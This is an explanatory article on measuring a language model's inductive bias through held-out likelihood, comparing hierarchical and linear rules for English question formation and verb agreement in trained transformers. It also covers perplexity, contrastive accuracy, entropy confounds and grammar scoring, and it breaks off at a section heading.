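# Held-out likelihood as evidence of which generalisation a language model prefers

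## What does it mean for a language model to prefer one generalisation?

Held-out likelihood is the probability a language model gives to text that was not in its training data. Researchers mostly use it to compare the general quality of models, counting a model as better if it gives this text a higher probability. Training data often fit several rules that disagree about new cases, and held-out likelihood can also be used more narrowly to tell which of these rules a model's behaviour follows, based on the probabilities it gives to those cases.

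Kharitonov and Chaabouni's *What They Do When in Doubt* (2020) includes this quiz question: if f(3) is 6, what is f(4)? The answer could be 6 if f always returns 6, 7 if f adds 3, or 8 if f doubles its input. Any other number also fits, because some function maps 3 to 6 and 4 to that number. The example doesn't determine the answer, so a learner's reply must come partly from the learner. Machine learning researchers call this contribution inductive bias, which Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in a survey by Gordon and DesJardins).

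Kharitonov and Chaabouni tried almost the same puzzle on neural networks. They trained each network on one example, in which the input was a string of a's and the output was twice as many b's. Then they tested it on inputs up to three letters shorter or longer. Three behaviours fit the training example perfectly. A network could double the length of the new input, add the length of the training input to it, or repeat the output it had memorised. Kharitonov and Chaabouni ran each set-up 100 times, changing only the seed, which sets the random starting point of training. LSTMs, an older recurrent design, doubled without a mistake in 94% of runs when the training input had 20 letters, and added in 95% of runs when it had 10. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, repeated the memorised output at every length tried.

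Doubling, adding and repeating are candidate rules here. Suppose the training inputs x₁ to xₙ have outputs y₁ to yₙ, and some further inputs are held back for testing. Two rules C₁ and C₂ are candidate rules if C₁(xᵢ) = C₂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training input xᵢ, but C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x) for at least one held-back input x. Training data are ambiguous when every candidate rule explains them equally well.

### Two rules for forming a question

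English yes-or-no questions are a less artificial example. To turn a statement into a question, an English speaker moves an auxiliary verb such as "does" or "don't" to the front, so "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?" This example comes from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, in which Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on sentences of this kind. The model has to learn which auxiliary to move. The linear rule is to move the first one in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule is to move the one that belongs to the main verb, and finding that one requires some grasp of how the words group into phrases.

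"My walrus does move" has only one auxiliary, so both rules move it. The rules can also agree when a sentence has two auxiliaries. In "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause "that do wait" modifies the object, which follows the main verb. The main verb's auxiliary is therefore still the first in the sentence, and both rules give "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A learner could read thousands of such pairs without seeing any evidence for one rule over the other.

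The hierarchical and linear rules produce different questions when a relative clause on the subject puts another auxiliary before the main one. From "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule forms "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule forms the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

McCoy, Frank and Linzen built the dataset in 2020 to exploit this. Half of its 100,000 training examples turn statements into questions, and none of those statements has a relative clause on the subject. In the other half, the model only has to copy a statement, and some of these statements do have subject relative clauses. A model that fails on "the walrus who doesn't sing" has therefore seen statements with that structure before, but has never seen one turned into a question.

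Linguists know this situation from the poverty of the stimulus argument. Chomsky argued that children are unlikely to hear enough of the sentences that would rule out the linear rule, so their knowledge of phrase structure must be innate. His empiricist critics reply that statistical regularities in speech could guide children instead. Experiments on language models borrow the argument's setup, usually without taking a position on how children learn.

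Researchers can also make ambiguous data by filtering ordinary text. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) did this with Wikipedia in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, for two rules about verb agreement. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with "dogs" under the hierarchical rule. Under the linear rule, it would agree with the nearest noun, "donkey", and become "plays". They parsed the corpus automatically and removed sentences with deeply nested clauses or with a noun phrase of any form between subject and verb. The second filter was this broad because other kinds of agreement, such as grammatical gender, can also reveal the hierarchical rule. Filtering gives a weaker guarantee that the data are ambiguous than writing a grammar that produces only the desired sentence types.

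### Probability, nats and perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text s is the product of these:

p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The product of many token probabilities is tiny, so in practice one adds their logarithms instead. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is minus the logarithm of its probability, or the sum of −log p over its tokens. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the NLL, one with probability one half adds 0.69 nats, and one with probability one in a thousand adds 6.9. If one text has an NLL one nat lower than another, the model gives it about 2.7 times the probability.

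The textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), *Speech and Language Processing*, has a convenient example from a small model of restaurant queries. That model looks back only one word, where a transformer can use all the preceding text, but the arithmetic is the same. For the query "I want English food" it gives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | NLL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.25 | 1.39 |
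| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| English | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The probabilities multiply to about 0.000031, and the negative log-probabilities add up to 10.39 nats. Longer texts nearly always have higher totals, so people usually divide by the number of tokens when comparing texts. Here that gives 2.08 nats per token, the log-perplexity. Its exponential, 8.0, is the perplexity. Roughly, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A toy language of three colour words, all equally probable at every step, has a perplexity of exactly 3.

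Almost two thirds of the total in the table comes from the word "English". Such uneven contributions matter when comparing rules, because candidate rules tend to disagree at very few places. In the walrus example, they first differ at the opening word of the question, "does" or "doesn't", which is the deciding token. Ahuja and colleagues compute the NLL over every token of the statement and the question together, 21 of them in the example about the waiting dogs.

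### Two kinds of accuracy

The obvious way to measure a model's accuracy is to have it generate answers and count the correct ones. Under greedy decoding, the model generates the most probable token at each step. Exact match, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) define it in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, requires every token of the correct answer to be generated this way. For question formation, Ahuja and colleagues check only the first word of the generated question.

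Contrastive accuracy is the share of test items on which the model gives the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Measuring it doesn't require generating text. After "my zebra by the yaks", for instance, the model is correct if it gives "swims" a higher probability than "swim". Yamaguchi and colleagues compare whole sentences instead, and count an item as correct when the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity.

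The measures can give different results on a single item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to begin the question about the walrus who doesn't sing, and gives 0.45 to "do", 0.35 to "does" and 0.15 to "doesn't". Its generated question starts with "do" and is wrong. Its contrastive answer is right, since "does" is more probable than "doesn't". The NLL also measures the size of that difference, with 1.05 nats for "does" and 1.90 for "doesn't". *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) describes perplexity as reflecting a model's confidence as well as its correctness. Accuracy doesn't change with confidence as long as the order of the options stays the same.

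A model that knows grammar won't necessarily give every grammatical sentence a higher probability than every ungrammatical one, because a sentence's probability also depends on what it says. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which assigns the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The paper notes that people have far more reason to write about one moon than about several. Comparing two sentences that carry nearly the same message and differ by one error largely cancels the effect of the message. Comparisons between whole test sets need the same caution, since their sentences may differ in content as well as in the rule they follow.

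The choice of measure also depends on the kind of model and on access to its probabilities. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for models that have only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, because they lack the question-and-answer format that exact match needs. Exact match is standard for models that have been trained further to act as assistants. Many commercial services hide or restrict the probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues note, which leaves outsiders with only the generated text.

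### Ordinary and rule-specific test sets

Held-out data is usually a random part of the collection that supplied the training data. Such a test set is in-distribution, so it has the same ambiguity as the training data. If no training example separates the linear rule from the hierarchical one, no test example will either.

Ahuja and colleagues therefore used two test sets for question formation. The in-distribution set has 1,000 examples of the same ambiguous types as the training data, and the generalisation set has 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. A model that followed the linear rule perfectly would score 100% on the in-distribution set and 0% on the generalisation set, while a perfectly hierarchical model would score 100% on both. The transformers trained to predict every token scored close to 100% on the in-distribution set. On the generalisation set they averaged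 roughly 75% over five seeds, with some runs reaching 100% and others falling well short, a difference that was not visible in the in-distribution scores.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that models with equally good scores on ordinary held-out data behaved very differently on tests built to probe a particular bias, even when the models differed only in their random seed. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical outcomes from health records. They describe ordinary evaluation as "agnostic to the particular inductive biases" of the model.

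A rule-specific test set consists of held-out examples that fit one candidate rule and break the other. For the walrus, both sets would contain the same statement, followed by "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" in the hierarchical set and "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" in the linear set. The linear set's answers are bad English, but they are needed for the comparison. One then checks which set has the lower average NLL, as Ahuja and colleagues did for verb agreement with test sets generated from two rival grammars.

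### What "prefers" means

A model prefers the hierarchical rule if it gives higher probability to text that fits that rule than to comparable text that fits the linear rule. Preference here means a tendency and does not imply that the model wants anything. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) bases a related test on the same idea, that how a model extrapolates from a small amount of information reveals its inductive bias.

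A preference is relative to the rules on the experimenter's list. In the puzzle of the a's and b's, the transformers followed neither adding nor doubling, so an experiment that compared only those two would have measured a preference between rules the transformers did not follow. Strictly, a preference also belongs to one trained model, whereas inductive bias is a property of the learner, meaning the architecture together with the training procedure. Establishing an inductive bias takes many runs, which is why Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each of their networks 100 times. They also measured preference by description length, the number of bits needed to encode the data while the model is still learning.

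A preference also doesn't show how the network works internally. Ahuja and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether their models internally learn the grammars that describe their behaviour, and one of their experiments shows why this caution is sensible. They took a partly trained model that scored 30% on the generalisation set for question formation and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, without changing any weights. One choice of heads left a network that scored 100% on the generalisation set. Another left a network that scored 0% there but still got every in-distribution example right, as the linear rule would. The model therefore contained a smaller network for each rule, and the 30% score measured only the behaviour of the whole model.

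## How can likelihood on two test sets separate rival rules?

Ahuja and colleagues made their rule-specific test sets for verb agreement by writing a pair of grammars. The hierarchical grammar builds a sentence out of phrases, while the linear grammar adds words from left to right, and each makes verbs agree according to its own rule. Both generate sentence types, which are sequences of word categories such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". The procedure then has four steps:

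1. List the sentence types that each grammar generates. There are 18 per grammar in a small version of the experiment and 180 in a large one.
2. Train a model on the types that appear in both lists, 12 in the small version and 120 in the large one. Ahuja and colleagues filled these types with words to make 50,000 training sentences for each version.
3. Make one test set from the types that only the hierarchical grammar generates, and another from those that only the linear grammar generates. Each set has 6 types in the small version and 60 in the large one.
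4. Calculate the NLL of every test sentence, average it within each set and compare the two averages.

A lower average on one set supports that set's rule more or less strongly depending on what else differs between the sets, so the easiest case to begin with is one where nothing else differs.

### One sentence with two verbs

"My zebra by the yaks swims" fits the hierarchical rule, and "My zebra by the yaks swim" fits the linear one. Suppose that after "my zebra by the yaks" a model gives "swims" a probability of 0.9 and "swim" 0.1. Suppose also that the other six tokens, including the full stop, cost 8 nats in total in both versions. The scores are then as follows, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

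| Score in nats | "swims" | "swim" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb only | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Whole sentence | 8.11 | 10.30 | 2.20 |
| Average over seven tokens | 1.16 | 1.47 | 0.31 |

The gap of 2.20 nats is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or ln 9, because the model gives "swims" nine times the probability of "swim". Averaging over the tokens divides the gap by seven, and a longer text would shrink it further. The two versions have perplexities of 3.2 and 4.4, which looks like a mild difference given the nine-to-one preference. A per-token gap therefore means little unless one knows how long the sentences are and how many deciding tokens they contain.

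The whole-sentence gap equals the verb gap here only because the example uses the same loss for every other token in both versions. Tokens before the verb always have the same loss, since their context is the same, but the loss on later tokens can differ. If the loss on the full stop were 0.1 nats after "swims" and 0.5 after "swim", the whole-sentence gap would grow to 2.60 nats.

This matters more for questions. The two questions about the walrus who doesn't sing differ at the first word, but the linear one also contains the phrase "who sing", with no auxiliary. That phrase never occurs in the training data, so a model would probably assign it low likelihood whichever rule it used to choose the first word. This lowers the linear question's whole-sentence score but doesn't affect its score at the deciding token. The whole-sentence score is still better for testing whether the model applies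 a rule throughout the sentence.

### What the size of the gap means

A model may follow one rule some of the time and the other rule the rest of the time. Let w be the weight it gives to the hierarchical rule at the deciding token, and let v be its probability of using the verb "swim" in either form. It then gives "swims" a probability of wv and "swim" (1 − w)v. The gap is

ln(wv) − ln((1 − w)v) = ln(w / (1 − w))

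The v cancels, so the formula also holds for a realistic model that spreads its probability over many verbs. Probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 give the same 2.20 nats as 0.9 and 0.1.

| Weight on the hierarchical rule (w) | Gap in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

A negative gap means the linear rule has more weight. A gap g at the deciding token gives the weight w = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), so a gap of 1 nat corresponds to a weight of about 0.73. This conversion doesn't work for per-token averages. Applied to the 0.31 nats in the zebra example, it would give 0.58 for a model whose actual weight is 0.9.

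### Entropy and divergence

Test sets made from two grammars usually contain different sentences, and these can differ in how predictable they are. Let q(s) be the probability of drawing sentence s when making a test set, and let p(s) be the probability the model gives to it. Over a large test set, the mean NLL approaches −Σ q(s) ln p(s), where the sum covers all possible sentences. Adding and subtracting ln q(s) inside the sum splits this into two parts:

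mean NLL = −Σ q(s) ln q(s) + Σ q(s) ln(q(s) / p(s)) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first part, H(q), is the entropy of the test data. It is the lowest average negative log-probability any model can achieve, and a model reaches it by giving each sentence its true probability. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which is the amount added by using p instead of the true probabilities q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

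Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, used this identity to measure how well neural networks learn artificial languages. They built 2,100 random automata, which are simple machines that generate strings with known probabilities, and trained networks on the strings. For each network, they estimated the mean NLL from a sample and subtracted the entropy, which they calculated exactly, to get the divergence.

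For two test sets, the difference in mean NLL is

[H(q_lin) − H(q_hier)] + [KL(q_lin‖p) − KL(q_hier‖p)]

The first bracket doesn't contain the model's probabilities, so if the entropies differ, it adds the same amount to the gap for every model.

Suppose a model has no preference and gives half of its probability to each grammar, spread evenly over that grammar's sentences. If the linear grammar generates twice as many sentences as the hierarchical one, each linear sentence gets half as much probability as each hierarchical sentence. The average negative log-likelihood per sentence is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, higher on the linear test set. On matched pairs, the same gap would mean that the model followed the hierarchical rule two thirds of the time.

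Equal entropies remove the first bracket, but the second can also contain more than preference. Take a set A of sentences that only one rule allows, and let p(A) be the total probability the model gives to the set. The divergence then splits again:

KL(q‖p) = −ln p(A) + KL(q‖p_A)

Here p_A is the model's distribution within the set, rescaled to sum to 1. The term −ln p(A) measures how much probability the rule's sentences receive as a group, which a test of preference should capture. The other term measures how well the model predicts which of those sentences will appear. It could differ between the sets only because one uses nouns that were rarer in training.

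Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, encountered the entropy problem with real text. They trained copies of GPT-2 on four natural languages and on altered versions of each, with every noun phrase in one fixed word order. Some of these orders exist in human languages, and others, such as "books three the fantastically interesting", don't. In every language, all five altered versions had lower perplexity than the original, although the differences were not significant in three of the four. Even English rewritten in its own usual order had slightly lower perplexity than ordinary English, though not significantly.

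The likely reason is that ordinary English has exceptions such as "a beautiful five days", where the adjective comes before the number. A fixed order removes these exceptions and makes the text more predictable. Yang and colleagues point out that this would lower perplexity even if the models had learned all the languages equally well. They also measured contrastive accuracy on pairs of sentences, one in the natural order and one in the altered order, counting the order each model was trained on as correct. Models trained on the natural order scored higher than models trained on either of the two orders not found in human languages, an advantage that perplexity had not shown.

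### Making the test sets comparable

The cleanest remedy is to build one test set from the other. White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, generated a set of sentences and rewrote each one in 64 word orders, using six switches such as whether the verb comes before its object. Each sentence keeps its probability when reordered, so all 64 versions have the same entropy. *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (2024) reuses these languages and concludes that differences in difficulty "can only stem from the model's biases". In White and Cotterell's experiment, LSTMs reached similar perplexities on all the orders, while transformers' perplexities varied considerably.

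For verb agreement, the equivalent step is to change the main verb of each sentence in the hierarchical test set to agree with the nearest noun. This gives matched pairs like the two zebra sentences, so both sets have the same entropy, sentence lengths and nouns. Ahuja and colleagues made a linear version of another test set this way, and used it when searching for the smaller networks inside their models.

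Hu and colleagues give a formal reason why matching works. In their account, a speaker has a message m with probability P(m) and makes a grammatical error with a small probability ε, choosing among K possible errors. The correct sentence has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and the version with one particular error has a probability of about P(m)ε(1 − ε)/K. Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε, which doesn't depend on how likely the message was.

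They tested the idea on large collections of sentence pairs. When they pooled the English sentences and ignored the pairing, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Within pairs, the grammatical sentence scored higher about 80% of the time. The improvement is modest, but many pairs in such collections differ by more than a single error, and pairing should help more when a program generates the pairs.

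If matched pairs aren't possible, giving both sets the same number of sentence types, as in the two pairs of grammars above, removes part of the difference in entropy. Choosing evenly among 60 types adds ln 60, or 4.09 nats, to the entropy, while choosing evenly among 30 adds 3.40. Equal counts don't control for the words that fill the types. If the sentences in one set have an extra noun, chosen evenly from 20, their entropy is 3.00 nats higher.

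The remaining option is to subtract a baseline, which is the loss on the same sentences under a model that encodes neither rule. If the grammar that generated the test set is known, one can subtract the exact entropy, as Borenstein and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues list simpler baselines for ordinary text. One assigns every word in the vocabulary the same probability, which gives a loss of 4.61 nats per token for a 100-word vocabulary and so corrects only for length. Another predicts each word from its overall frequency, which also corrects for rare words. Neither can correct for a common noun in an unlikely combination, and a baseline that did might already encode one of the rules.

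### Predicting the model's outputs

NLL measures how probable a rule's outputs are under the model. Kharitonov and Chaabouni used this measure and also tested how well each rule predicted the model's outputs, by calculating the share of seeds whose outputs matched the rule on every test input.

Counting the runs that follow a rule perfectly can give a quite different impression from measuring likelihood. In one task, networks saw four training examples, each with a string of nine letters as input and a single letter as output. The output was the middle letter, which is also the fifth, so either rule fit the examples. The networks were then tested on strings of other lengths, where the two rules differ. Among LSTMs without attention, 5% of runs always produced the middle letter and none always produced the fifth, so by this measure nearly all the runs followed neither rule. But when the networks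 were retrained as each group of answers arrived, the total negative log-likelihood averaged 31 nats for the middle-letter outputs and 62 for the fifth-letter outputs. The networks therefore clearly preferred the middle-letter rule, even though few runs followed it perfectly.

The likelihood gap can also mislead when a model gives both continuations little probability. Suppose it gives "swims" 0.009, "swim" 0.001 and the remaining 0.99 to words that make no sense after "my zebra by the yaks". The log-likelihood gap still favours "swims" by ln 9, but neither rule predicts what the model will usually write. Reporting the combined probability of the two verbs alongside the gap would reveal this, as would generating some text.

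Agreement with a rule also depends on how one generates the text. If the model assigns probability 0.9 to "swims" and 0.1 to "swim", greedy decoding always produces "swims", as the hierarchical rule predicts, while random sampling produces "swim" one time in ten. The KL divergence also depends on its direction. It is 0.11 nats from the rule to the model but infinite from the model to the rule, because the rule assigns zero probability to "swim", which the model sometimes produces.

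Likelihood on the two test sets cannot separate rules that agree on the test items. Ahuja and colleagues point out that a model could choose the right main verb by making it agree with the first noun in the sentence. This shortcut and the hierarchical rule both produce "my zebra by the yaks swims", so telling them apart requires sentences with more than one verb.

### How many sentences and how many seeds

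Matched pairs also reduce the number of test sentences needed. Suppose the total NLL varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 3 nats, while the gap within pairs has a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the mean gap is about 0.03 nats. With two unmatched sets of 1,000 sentences, it is 0.13, and each set would need 18,000 sentences to match the precision of the pairs. White and Cotterell used the matching in their statistical analysis by giving each sentence its own difficulty term, shared across all 64 word orders.

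Ten thousand sentences made from six types are still a small sample of structures, because they differ mostly in their nouns and verbs. For a claim about sentence types the model hasn't seen, it is safer to average the gap within each type and then look at how much the averages vary between types.

Adding test sentences cannot make up for having few training runs. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on question formation, with 50 seeds for each mixture of training data. Every run whose behaviour settled ended at either 100% or 0% on the hierarchical test. With some mixtures, different seeds ended at opposite extremes, so an average of 50% would not have matched any settled run.

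Using a continuous measure such as NLL doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and replaced the final attention layer and output layer of each with random values. They trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. The copies split into one group that scored close to zero on multiple-choice questions and another that at least answered in the right format. Their NLL also fell into two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001).

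If half of all seeds lead to each rule, three runs will all follow the same rule a quarter of the time, and five runs will about 6% of the time. If only one seed in five leads to the linear rule, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will follow it, and 14 runs are needed for a 95% chance that at least one will. Yang and colleagues used three seeds and Ahuja and colleagues used five, enough to reveal a large and consistent preference but not to estimate how often training leads to the other rule. For a claim about an architecture or a training method, the sample size is the number of runs, so researchers should report the gap for each run separately.

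Qin and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 training steps. In some runs, scores on the hierarchical test swung back and forth while scores on ordinary test data stayed stable. The result of such a run depends on when training stops, so researchers should choose the stopping point before they see the gap or report the gap at several points in training.

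## What did the test show for verb agreement in transformers?

In 2024, Ahuja and colleagues ran the verb-agreement comparison on transformers they had trained from scratch. Models trained on 120 ambiguous sentence types gave a clearly lower NLL to the hierarchical test set than to the linear one, while those trained on only 12 types gave both sets about the same NLL. The comparison was part of an attempt to explain why transformers ever learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data, since some earlier experiments had suggested they don't.

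### The dispute over hierarchical generalisation

Early experiments with question formation mostly favoured the linear rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen found in 2020 that recurrent networks followed the hierarchical rule consistently only if they had a tree-shaped design and received the phrase structure of each sentence along with its words. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Petty and Frank found an even stronger linear preference in small transformers on the same task. Over ten seeds, which barely differed, the median share of questions that began with the hierarchically correct word was 0.03%, compared with 32.9% for one type of recurrent network. The transformers also followed linear rules when they had to put a verb into the present tense, insert "not" or work out who "himself" refers to. But in 2023 Murty and colleagues reported that transformers began to follow the hierarchical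 rule for question formation and tense if training continued long after they had mastered the training examples.

Ahuja and colleagues attribute the conflict to the training objective, the quantity minimised in training. The earlier networks had a sequence-to-sequence objective, which counts only the answer's tokens towards the loss. Murty and colleagues trained language models, for which every token counts, including those of the original statement. When Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, only language modelling gave high generalisation accuracy on all of them. On question formation it averaged 76%. The best average they got from the other four objectives was 60%, even after varying the depth, width and number of attention heads. That result came from a variant that differs from language modelling only in omitting the loss on the input. On two other tasks, the same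 variant matched language modelling with some settings, so the loss on the input may not always be necessary. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as a language model, which suggests that the preference doesn't depend on the transformer design.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language modelling has this effect because a model has to predict every word, and phrase structure may be the simpler way to account for all the dependencies in a sentence together. "Take the first one" looks simpler when the task is only to choose which auxiliary to move. To test their explanation, they wrote each rule out as a grammar, which gave them a measure of its simplicity.

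### The task and the grammars

The simple agreement task uses single sentences in the present tense. Question formation would have needed a more complicated kind of grammar that generates a statement and its question as a pair. In a training sentence such as "my zebra by the yak swims", the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject, so the verb fits both rules. In the test sentences, the two nouns differ in number, as with one zebra by several yaks.

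The hierarchical grammar is context-free. Each of its rules replaces a symbol with two further symbols or with a single word category. For example, one rule might split a sentence into a singular noun phrase and a singular verb phrase. The noun phrase can then take a prepositional phrase without affecting the verb. The linear grammar is regular, so each rule produces one word category followed by at most one further symbol. That symbol has to encode everything the rest of the sentence depends on, such as whether the latest noun was singular.

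| Grammar | Sentence types | Symbols | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small context-free | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| Small regular | 18 | 14 | 22 |
| Large context-free | 180 | 25 | 38 |
| Large regular | 180 | 41 | 63 |

Sentences in the small grammars vary in whether the nouns are singular or plural, whether the verb takes an object, and whether the nouns have prepositional phrases. The large grammars add relative clauses, which can modify the subject or the object. A context-free grammar can reuse its rules for a phrase wherever that phrase occurs, while a regular grammar often needs a new set of rules for each position. This is probably why the two small grammars are almost the same size, but the large regular grammar is much bigger than the large context-free one.

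The training data come from the 12 types that the small grammars share and the 120 that the large ones share. Ahuja and colleagues also scored two simpler grammars on these types, neither of which has a rule for agreement. A flat grammar lists the training types and generates nothing else. A one-state grammar lets any word category follow any other.

### Scoring a grammar

The scoring method comes from Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, who asked whether an ideal learner could work out from the speech that children hear that English has phrase structure. They compared grammars by Bayes' rule. For a grammar G and a set of sentence types D,

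ln p(G | D) = ln p(G) + ln p(D | G) + constant

A grammar's log-posterior is the sum of its log-prior, its log-likelihood and a constant. The log-prior is higher for simpler grammars, and the log-likelihood is higher for grammars that fit the data closely. The constant is the same for every grammar, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

A grammar's prior is the product of the probabilities of the random choices that generate it: how many symbols it has, how many rules each symbol has, how probable each rule is and what each rule produces. A grammar that requires more choices therefore has a lower prior. In the main calculation by Ahuja and colleagues, the probability of having n symbols is 0.5ⁿ, so each extra symbol lowers the log-prior by 0.69 nats, and its rules lower it further.

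The likelihood is calculated from the probability that a grammar gives each sentence type. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules that generate the type, added up over every way the grammar can generate it. An algorithm sets the rule probabilities to fit the training types as well as possible, and each type counts once, however many sentences it supplied. The flat grammar, for example, gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, so its log-likelihood is −120 × ln 120, or about −574, which is the highest any grammar can reach on 120 types.

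Ahuja and colleagues obtained these scores, in nats:

| Score | One-state | Context-free | Regular | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-prior, 120 types | −58 | −367 | −619 | −4567 |
| Log-likelihood, 120 types | −2297 | −639 | −616 | −574 |
| Log-posterior, 120 types | −2355 | −1006 | −1235 | −5141 |
| Log-prior, 12 types | −51 | −169 | −190 | −281 |
| Log-likelihood, 12 types | −121 | −34 | −30 | −30 |
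| Log-posterior, 12 types | −172 | −203 | −220 | −311 |

On the diverse data, the context-free grammar has the highest posterior, 229 nats above the regular grammar, which makes it about 10⁹⁹ times as probable. The regular grammar fits the training data better by 23 nats, but it is less simple, so its log-prior is 252 nats lower. On fit alone, the linear rule would rank above the hierarchical one, and the flat list would rank above both.

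With 12 types, the one-state grammar ranks first. It fits the data 87 nats worse than the context-free grammar, but its simplicity gives it a high enough prior to outweigh this. With so little data to explain, phrase rules don't improve the fit enough to justify their added complexity. The context-free grammar still beats the regular one by 17 nats, so a comparison of only those two would have predicted a hierarchical preference on the small data as well.

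Perfors and colleagues had found a similar progression in recordings of adults talking to a child called Adam. They made smaller collections by keeping only the more frequent sentence types. The flat grammar scored highest on 8 types, the one-state grammar on 37 and 67 types, and a context-free grammar on 268 or more. On the full set of 2,336 types, their best hand-written context-free grammar scored 101 nats higher than the best regular one.

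### The transformers' scores

Every number in that table describes a grammar and its fit to the training data, and is calculated without a transformer. Ahuja and colleagues measured the transformers' own likelihoods on the two rule-specific test sets. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit, as does a lower NLL.

Ahuja and colleagues' standard model had six layers and 18 million parameters, and treated each word as one token. It trained for 200,000 steps, or 32 passes through its 50,000 training sentences. They measured the average NLL on each test set and main-verb accuracy on the hierarchical set. A model that followed the linear rule would score 0% on this accuracy, which is contrastive.

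| Training data | NLL on the test sets | Main-verb accuracy | Grammar with the highest posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 types | Clearly lower on the hierarchical set | Near 100% | Context-free |
| 12 types | Similar on both | Near 50% | One-state |

The NLL results match the grammar scores. The models preferred the hierarchical rule where the hierarchical grammar had the highest posterior, and showed no overall preference where a grammar with no agreement rule had the highest posterior. However, equal average NLLs can arise in several ways, and a network can contain working versions of both rules at once, as the pruning experiments showed for question formation.

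The accuracies make the NLL result on the diverse data more convincing. Main-verb accuracy compares two forms of one verb after the same words, so it can't be affected by one test set being more predictable than the other. A score near 100% means the models gave the hierarchical form a higher probability than the other form in almost every sentence, though not necessarily by much.

A model that makes every verb agree with the first noun can still get the main verb right, so Ahuja and colleagues also measured all-verb accuracy on the models trained on 120 types. They gave a model the words before each verb in turn and counted the sentence as correct only if the model got every verb form right. In "my zebra that the yaks entertain swims", the first-noun rule gives the correct "swims" but the incorrect "entertains". Always following that rule scores 33% on this measure. The transformers did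 substantially better, so the rule alone can't explain their main-verb scores.

Other models appear to have taken the shortcut. On a related task, turning past-tense sentences into the present, transformers trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective had almost the same main-verb accuracy as the language models. Ahuja and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each word's grammatical category from the networks' activations. The classifiers were right 99% of the time for the language model and 50% for the sequence-to-sequence model. A separate measure of how closely a network's computation resembles a tree rose during training for the language model but stayed low throughout for the sequence-to-sequence model. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the sequence-to-sequence model had learned something like the first-noun rule, although these measurements are only indirect evidence of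 that.

### Models of different depths

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the small-data experiment with models of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers, in case the lack of preference came from the choice of model size. The models did not prefer the hierarchical rule at any depth. The two-layer models followed the linear rule, with lower NLL on the linear test set and main-verb accuracy of around 0%. Models with more than four layers showed no preference either way.

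The two-layer result provides a check on the method. If the linear test set were simply harder to predict, its NLL would tend to be higher whatever rule a model followed. Here it was lower, which agrees with the accuracy score, so the comparison can detect either preference, at least for the small grammars.

This result also fits poorly with the explanation from simplicity. A grammar's posterior depends on the training data and the prior, so it is the same whether the transformer has two layers or twelve. The one-state grammar scored highest on the small data, which predicts no preference, but the two-layer models had a strong preference. So at least in small networks, something about the architecture also affects which rule the model learns.

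### How robust the grammar scores are

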